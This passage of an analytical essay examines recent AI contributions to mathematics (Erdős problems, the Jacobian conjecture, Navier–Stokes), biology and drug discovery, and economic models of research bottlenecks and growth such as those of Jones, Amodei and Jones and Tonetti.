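| 548: trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
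| 571: how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. In the set 1, 2, 4 and 8, no two different groups of numbers have the same total. Erdős conjectured that in any set of n positive whole numbers with this property, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best human construction had reduced the fraction to about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough.

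### What a few solutions say about difficulty

Astra solved two problems on every attempt, failed 56 on every attempt, and had mixed results on only three. We would expect this if the difficulty of the problems varies far more than the width of each success curve. The 172 failures make it likely that Astra's average chance per attempt on those 56 problems was below 1.7%. On the logistic curve, a problem with that chance is about four widths above the solver's ability. Three failures on a single problem are only weak evidence of a low chance, though, because a solver with a 30% chance would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

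The additional $200,000 or so bought three more solutions at around $67,000 each, a higher price per solution than before. Some of that money went on solving the same problems again, so the real increase in price was smaller.

By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), with many of the solutions coming in a single release from OpenAI. Astra's earlier failures gave little indication of how soon others would be solved, because they showed that most problems were beyond it at a cost of a few hundred dollars, but not how far beyond. OpenAI used a stronger model and did not work under Epoch's budget, so the increase reflects both greater ability and an unknown amount of extra computing.

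The list is also not a random sample of mathematics. It reflects Bloom's taste, seven of its problems concern one kind of number set, and he put no upper limit on difficulty. People had already failed to solve each problem on the list, so it leaves out the questions that human mathematicians do well on.

Requiring a Lean proof may also hide some successes. An OpenAI model took 18 pages to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the argument used. A model with a correct idea could easily run out of money before finishing such a translation.

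### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that if two different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output, then inputs that are far apart never do either.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture he had found with Claude Fable 5. It is a short formula that turns three numbers into three others. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). It can be extended to any longer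 list of numbers by leaving the additional numbers unchanged. The conjecture remains open for lists of two.

Blind search would have been very unlikely to find the formula. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculated that 1,299 equations have to hold at once, while a typical polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He also explained the counterexample geometrically. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be factored into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, since any of the roots can go into the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic, and a suitable restriction of this operation gives the counterexample.

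Mathematicians quickly built on the result. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives a simpler way to reach it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) shows how to make functions in which arbitrarily many inputs share an output. So the problem had structure that people had missed for 87 years but could understand within days of seeing the answer. We can't tell from the formula whether Claude found it by starting from this geometry or by trying many candidates.

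### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The official wording allows an example with an outside force acting on the fluid, provided the force is also smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented such an example. In it, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it spinning, and a shrinking vortex speeds up without limit within a finite time.

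About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together on this problem, producing roughly 130 billion tokens, and found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. OpenAI's staff also steered the work by setting separate groups of agents to prove and disprove the claim, passing useful findings between groups, and giving the agents a solution that other agents had found to a related problem about frictionless fluids.

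The main strategy came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The force they needed was not smooth, and the AI systems overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

GPT-6 Astra translated the result into Lean in another 17 hours. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs.

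Other advances have needed far less computing. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. The work took two sessions and 31 million tokens, about 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes total. Anthropic attributes the success partly to earlier work by mathematicians and partly to Claude's approach of analysing a whole mathematical space at once.

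On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts vary too much to judge as a group. They include the proofs that settled many of Bloom's 68 and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians have complained that AI companies are publishing papers almost nobody can follow, and will need a long time to work out which of the 722 contain new ideas.

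The claims have since become larger and harder to check. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the Riemann proof. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the real problems. The fluid proof, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, also depends on a numerical certificate the team had not released.

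Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand parts of the Riemann proof. This affects how valuable the proof is, because mathematicians usually want to know why something is true. They also need good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statement than to prove it. Their test supplies the statement, so it doesn't measure the ability to discover one.

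### AlphaEvolve and the best known results

The goal of some problems is to find the best possible object of a certain kind, so researchers can count how often a machine beats the human record. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so.

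In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner followed this up by testing AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on several.

The first set suggests that people had left room for improvement in at least roughly a fifth of the problems. Where AlphaEvolve only matched the human record, that record may be the best possible, or AlphaEvolve may have got stuck in the same place. The size of each improvement also matters. One problem is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size. In three dimensions the answer is known to be 12, so there is no room for improvement. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, an improvement of under 0.2%. The best proven upper limit is around 870, so the remaining room for improvement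 could be anything from zero to more than 270 balls.

Neither set was a random sample. AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly, and automated trial and error works best on problems that have one.

### Software that people make and software that people use

Programmers can test whether code does what they intended, but they can't test in advance whether anyone will want it. Most studies of AI coding tools measure output. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that an early AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%.

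MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a later study by Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law offers one explanation for the gap between activity and releases. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and made up 36% of the work behind a release, the whole job would speed up by a factor of

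1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

The rest of the work includes deciding what to build and reviewing the code. Activity is a crude measure of speed because developers may write more code than they need, so the 36% is only an illustration.

Downloads may have lagged because users have limited time and already have programs that meet most of their needs. If so, the returns to producing more software are falling. But downloads leave out tools that companies build for their own staff, and they may not rise when an existing program gets better. The study also compares amounts of software, so it provides little evidence about the value of one much better program, which a more capable developer might create after seeing an unmet need.

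### Within reach, or a backlog

The mathematical results could mean that a slightly stronger reasoner can make many discoveries, and that more will become possible as models improve. Or the results could come from a temporary backlog of neglected problems, like the kind described earlier.

There is good evidence of a backlog. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. After Astra proved that non-sofic groups, a type of algebraic structure, exist, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved it too in ordinary chat sessions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At least two weaker models could therefore have solved the problem earlier if someone had asked, although knowing that a problem is solvable helps a great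 deal.

Even a famous problem can be neglected. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for a central theory in particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the proof, though they did not claim to understand all 1,147 pages. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the field needed more able people rather than intelligence beyond the human level. He thinks the second half, for which nobody has done similar groundwork, is still far off.

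Bloom's 68 problems are harder to explain as a backlog, because most have received much attention in recent decades. Solutions can also bring new problems within reach. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, related techniques led to solutions to other important problems.

Solve rates over the next year should help separate the two explanations. About a quarter of Bloom's 68 problems were solved in roughly two months. If a quarter of the remainder were solved every two months, only about nine would still be open at the end of October 2027. If AI is mostly clearing a backlog, the rate should drop soon and leave most of the 51 currently open problems unsolved. Some slowdown would fit either explanation, because the easiest problems are solved first in both cases.

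Tests at a fixed budget would be more informative, since companies can keep the total number of solved problems rising for a while by spending more. If discoveries continue well beyond the human level, each stronger model should solve many problems for $300 that its predecessor could not solve in several attempts. Researchers could also compare problems that have attracted hundreds of papers with equally old ones that have attracted almost none. If AI is clearing a backlog, its successes should be concentrated among the neglected problems and then become rare, while most of the heavily studied ones remain unsolved.

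## Research that depends on experiments

A computer can check a finished proof without waiting for anything in the outside world. But a biologist who wants to know whether a gene contributes to a disease may have to grow cells for weeks, and a doctor testing a drug may have to follow patients for years. If thinking cannot shorten that time, a stronger reasoner would soon have little to do except wait for results.

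### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that lacks something else may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei lists five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to divide and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, which has many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out many shortcuts. Physics sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

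Amodei expects many of these limits to loosen over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or help build a bigger accelerator.

He estimates that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can both analyse data and direct experiments. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for observing or changing living things. He argues that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers.

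He gives three reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. And they often began as small projects that few people believed in, so money was not the main constraint. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. But he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too much would have to go right the first time.

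These reasons are suggestive, but the history of CRISPR, Amodei's main example of a late discovery, is ambiguous. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Researchers in Japan noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, and others showed in 2012 that it could cut DNA at a chosen place, a gap that matches Amodei's figure of 25 years. But the first evidence that it was a defence system was published only in 2005, when biologists found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could hardly have found this much sooner, because databases held few viral sequences to compare. Missing data probably explains a large part of the delay.

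### Jones's model of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives Amodei's question a mathematical form. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large number of tasks, none of which can fully replace another. The rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ), with θ below zero,

where r is the amount of work that gets done on a task and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1. If θ = −1 and the output of one task becomes infinite, this average rises only from 1 to 2. With more negative values of θ, it rises even less.

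In Jones's model, machines, which include microscopes as well as AI, do a given share of research tasks, and people do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. Jones shows that a 1% increase in machines' average productivity then speeds up progress by at most 1% times machines' share of the budget. People account for about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, so the gain is at most about a third of 1%. It shrinks as machines become more productive, because the laboratory then spends a smaller share of its budget on them.

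His formula also implies a ceiling. Progress per dollar is proportional to

[γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

Here μ/M is the cost of a unit of work when a machine does it, and w/H is the cost when a person does it. If M becomes infinite, machine work is free and the first term disappears. Dividing by the value for research that people do alone, with γ = 0, gives the greatest possible speed-up:

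(1 − γ)^(−1/b) = (1 − γ)^(−(θ − 1)/θ).

| Share of tasks that machines do (γ) | Greatest speed-up if θ = −1 | Greatest speed-up with the strictest bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

If machines do half the tasks for free, the same people can put twice as much work into each remaining task. With the strictest bottlenecks, where θ approaches minus infinity, progress only doubles. If θ = −1, progress quadruples, because unlimited work on the automated tasks partly makes up for limited work on the others.

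In his own examples, Jones assumes that machines account for a third of spending in today's laboratories. With θ = −1, making those machines ten times as productive would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Making them a hundred times as productive would make it 2.0 times as fast, and making them infinitely productive would make it 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of the machine work, and ordinary equipment and buildings accounted for the rest, even infinitely productive AI would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

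Much larger gains are possible if AI takes over work from people. Jones supposes that machines now do half of all tasks. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90% of them, it would be 225 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's if they took over 60% of the human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they took over 80%.

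Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do probably matters much more than how well it does a few of them. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics. His model has separate inputs for range and productivity, but a more intelligent system may be able to do tasks that a weaker one could not. The ceilings in the table therefore apply to a fixed range of tasks, and greater intelligence could raise them by widening that range.

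The evidence on θ is limited. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. However, they studied how results varied with the people on a team, so machines could behave differently. Jones adds that computers can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. He makes a similar point about AlphaFold and drug design. These examples show that bottlenecks exist, but they are weak evidence of how strong those bottlenecks are. Infinite productivity at a task that makes up 5% of research speeds up progress by only 11% if θ = −1 and 17% if θ = −0.5.

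Jones's equations also suggest that Amodei's forecast would require more than a tenfold speed-up. In the model, reaching a given level of knowledge takes a fixed total of effective research. If research spending grew by 3% a year, total spending would be about 636 times this year's over the next 100 years, and about 12 times over the next 10. To fit a century of progress into a decade, AI would have to make each dollar about 55 times as productive. With θ = −1, even infinitely productive machines would have to take over about 80% of human research tasks to achieve that. The required productivity gain would be smaller if AI led people to spend far more on research.

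### Choosing better experiments

Jones's model leaves out waiting time. A laboratory can spend its savings on more cell cultures, but the cells will not divide any faster. Better judgement can still reduce how many experiments a project needs and how many of them must run one after another.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 genes controls a trait, and an experiment that switches off any chosen set of genes takes a week. Testing the genes one at a time could take 1,023 weeks, or almost 20 years. Switching off half the remaining suspects each week and checking whether the trait disappears would take ten weeks. Numbering the genes in binary, with ten digits each, and running ten experiments at once would take one week. Each experiment switches off every gene that has a 1 in a particular position, so its result gives one digit of the controlling gene's number.

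No reasoner can be sure of finding the gene with fewer than ten yes-or-no results, because nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Real biology is also more complicated, since genes interact and a cell with half its genes switched off would die. But a new instrument can reduce the number of experiments needed by giving more than a yes or no from each one. Biologists can now use CRISPR to switch off different genes in millions of cells in one dish, one gene per cell, then sequence the DNA to find out which changes mattered. This supports Amodei's emphasis on new tools.

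In drug discovery, the choice of test matters even more. Developers start with thousands or millions of molecules and use cheap tests on proteins, cells and animals to choose the few they will try in people. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled this as a search for rare successes. In their model, each molecule has a test score and a true quality, which is how well it would work in people. The correlation between the two, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks molecules perfectly, and one with a ρ of 0 is useless.

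A simplified version of their calculation shows why ρ matters so much. If test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, the molecule with the highest test score has an expected true quality of ρ times that score, with both measured in standard deviations above the average molecule. The table gives this expected quality for a developer who picks that molecule.

| Molecules tested | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
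|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.94 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Choosing from a thousand molecules using a test with a correlation of 0.6 works as well as choosing from a million using one with a correlation of 0.4. Scannell and Bosley's full model gives similar results. A gain of 0.1 in correlation, which many drug researchers would consider too small to notice, can outweigh a tenfold or hundredfold increase in the number of molecules tested. In another example, they accept the top tenth of molecules at each stage of testing. One test with a correlation of 0.9 then finds one good drug per 14 molecules. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 each need 33 molecules to find one, and three with correlations of 0.6 each need 70.

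The research cost of each new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools improved enormously. DNA sequencing, for example, became over a billion times faster. Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests that predict human results well soon lead to good treatments and are then no longer needed, so research moved on to diseases with worse tests, where faster tools help little. This is a hypothesis, and stricter regulation or competition from good existing drugs may also have raised costs.

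Their model offers some support to both sides of the argument about returns. A billionfold improvement in one part of research did not visibly speed up the arrival of new drugs, which fits Jones's bottlenecks. But a reasoner that could choose or invent slightly better tests might achieve more than all that extra speed did. It is hard to know which tests are better. Scannell and Bosley say that estimates of predictive validity are at best educated guesses, because nobody can try a large number of molecules in people to find out. A stronger reasoner could learn more from past trials, but it would have only the results of about a thousand approved drugs and the failures that companies have recorded.

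### Faster trials, simulation and redesign

Better drugs would also make some trials smaller. Amodei argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. A trial needs about 1,570 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation, but only about 16 per group if the benefit is a whole standard deviation.

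Safety testing is harder to speed up. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works. Some outcomes also take years to appear. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within about a year, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. Those trials finished quickly partly because infections were common. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would take much longer, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted who would develop the disease. They would have to check that sign against what happened to patients later, though old medical records and stored blood samples might let them do this without following new patients for years.

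Simulation can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold, for example, predicted more than 200 million protein structures after learning from an archive of roughly 170,000. No comparable archive exists for how the whole human body responds to new drugs. A simulated patient is also a test in Scannell and Bosley's sense, so running it a billion times helps little if its results correlate poorly with those of real patients.

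Other delays disappear when someone redesigns the process. Luebbert's *agents in biology* describes a study in which AI agents had to retrieve genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets. After the researchers gave them a purpose-built retrieval tool, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The bottleneck was a database designed for people, and removing it did not require a smarter model. A smarter model might find many such improvements, but the people who run laboratories, databases and trials would still have to adopt them.

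### Drugs designed with AI

Clinical trials so far suggest that AI has improved the design of molecules more than the choice of what they should do in the body. A 2024 study by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed drugs that AI had helped to discover. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, 21 succeeded, or about 88%, compared with the usual 40% to 65%. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 out of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. Ten trials are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

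Scannell and Bosley's model could explain this pattern. An AI that perfectly predicts the results of a laboratory test makes the test almost free, but its predictions correlate with results in humans no better than the test does. If the test uses the wrong protein for the disease, a molecule perfectly designed to act on that protein will still fail in phase 2 trials.

AI also chose the target for rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week phase 2 trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 71 patients took part, so larger trials need to confirm the result. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate, but reaching the published result took about four more years.

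AI could make drug development much more productive without making trials faster, by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose each drug that enters trials costs $100 million to test and one in ten succeeds, so each approved drug costs $1 billion in trials. If better choices doubled the success rate, that cost would fall to $500 million, and the same trial capacity would yield twice as many drugs. Phase 2 success rates are therefore a better measure of AI's contribution than the number of molecules it designs.

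Recent language models have also done well at the earliest stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Anthropic published the figures itself, but two outside laboratories did the testing. Better designs reduce the number of experiments needed. If one design in 1,000 works, a laboratory has to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one that works, but if one in five works, it needs to test only 14. However, attaching to a target is an early step towards a drug, and laboratories can check it quickly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast.

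### An enzyme system in viruses

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART.

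The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system, and estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months for the search. Yet 950 agents worked for 21 hours, a total of almost 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The advantage therefore came from running many copies at once, and the result is little evidence that Claude understood more than an expert would have.

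Human scientists then had to do the experiments. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they re-examined data from a 2022 infection experiment and put the repeats into *E. coli*. In both cases, they found that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses those RNA molecules, or that the system can edit genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary.

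Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes the same viral sequences. He told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The team says it had studied the system for four years. Anthropic disputes his account.

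If information from the Copenhagen team reached Claude, we can learn almost nothing from the case about Claude's ability to make discoveries. If it did not, Claude found in a day something that a human group had also found, which is evidence of speed but not of insight beyond the human level. The comparison between 21 hours and four years is also misleading, because a research group does much more in four years than search a database.

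A similar case from 2025 has the same weakness. José Penadés of Imperial College London spent ten years studying how some drug-resistant bacteria arise, and his team concluded that the bacteria acquire tails from different viruses, which let them spread between species. Sözcü's *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm! Bilim insanlarının yıllarını alan sonuca iki günde ulaştı*, citing the BBC, reports that Google's AI co-scientist reached the same idea in two days, although the team had not published it. But the ten years included the laboratory work that supported the idea, and the AI did none of that work. The AI also suggested an idea the team had never considered, and they began to investigate it. If experiments confirm this new idea, it would be better evidence of insight than the AI's match with the team's earlier conclusion.

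The next stage of the work on ART will test how far AI can speed up experimental biology. Researchers took about 20 years after noticing the repeats in CRISPR to confirm by experiment what the system does. If Claude and its human colleagues work out the function of ART within a year or two, some of the speedup will come from better laboratory tools and from what biologists learned from CRISPR. Researchers could isolate AI's contribution by giving comparable unexplained systems to teams with and without AI and recording how many experiments each team needs.

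## From better answers to economic output

A new drug helps nobody until someone has tested, manufactured and prescribed it, no matter how quickly a machine found the molecule. Most of what people buy requires a similar series of steps, so a machine can make some kinds of work almost free without making people much richer.

In a 2023 essay, Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, imagine an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. They suggest that if AI made writing a hundred times faster, the economy might only double in size. Suppose, for example, that people want one opinion piece with each building, and that each took a year of work before AI. A pair would now take 1.01 years of work instead of two, and even instant writing would only double the number of pairs.

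### When one kind of work can't replace another

Real buyers are more flexible than that. Economists measure their flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another, people buy about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the goods are called complements. The extra purchases don't make up for the lower price, so the good that got cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. When σ is above 1, the goods are called substitutes, and the one that got cheaper takes a larger share.

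Suppose an economy spends half its income on cognitive work, C, and half on physical work, P, and we set the amount of each to 1. The formula for total output then has the same form as the one for progress in Jones's model of research:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 1, this becomes √(C × P). The table shows how total output changes from a starting value of 1 if AI multiplies cognitive work while physical work stays the same.

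| σ | 10 times the cognitive work | 100 times | Unlimited | Share of spending on cognitive work at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | under 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | 91% |

With σ at 0.3, the first tenfold increase in cognitive work brings nearly all the gain that any amount could bring, and the second raises output by only about 0.2%. With σ at 2, the second tenfold increase multiplies output by seven. However, the formula treats better thinking as more thinking. An invention that no number of ordinary workers would have produced is hard to represent as an increase in C, especially if it also increases P.

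The economist William Baumol described the pattern in the 1960s. Technology has since made televisions and food much cheaper. Health care and education have been harder to make efficient, and they take a growing share of income.

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones (who later developed the model of laboratory research described above) and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI. They argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" (quoted by Ramani and Wang), and that this applies to producing ideas as well as goods. If AI summarises every paper instantly but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes, research can go no faster than the pipetting. The three economists also noted that growth could become explosive if AI automated everything, including research.

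### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to put numbers on this argument. They call tasks weak links because the scarcest ones hold back total output, and they set σ between tasks at 0.3. If AI made some tasks free and unlimited and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the share of national income that those tasks accounted for beforehand. Software accounts for about 2%, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If all the cognitive work that people do accounts for a third of income, making it free and unlimited would raise output by just under a fifth.

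In that calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. If they could all move into the remaining human tasks and do them equally well, they would double the labour there, and output would rise by about 48% under the same formula. Companies would also invest in whatever had become scarce. The elasticity matters even more, because with σ at 0.75, free cognitive work would multiply output by 3.4 even if the displaced workers stayed idle.

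The evidence for a low σ is mostly indirect. Studies of how easily machines replace labour usually find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are upper limits for σ, because they include cases where a machine takes over a task entirely. They also point to computers. Chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of American business income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, has since fallen to 3.0%. We would expect this if computing complements other work. But those computers needed people to do the surrounding tasks, and a machine that can take over those tasks may not follow the same pattern.

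Past growth also seems to have come from using machines for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, even with the same improvements in machines. But they got the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, and the result is very sensitive to that share. Their main estimate is that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

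Their simulations of the future let automation produce ideas, which then bring more automation. If machines improve at the rate typical of American business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This impossible result arises because the equations leave out limits such as land and energy.

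In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year if some tasks still need people. Decades of ordinary growth statistics might therefore be a very poor guide to the distant future.

Forecasts for the near future also vary widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel replaced some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Charles Jones about how tightly growth will be constrained.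 It predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones expects and that growth will therefore reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

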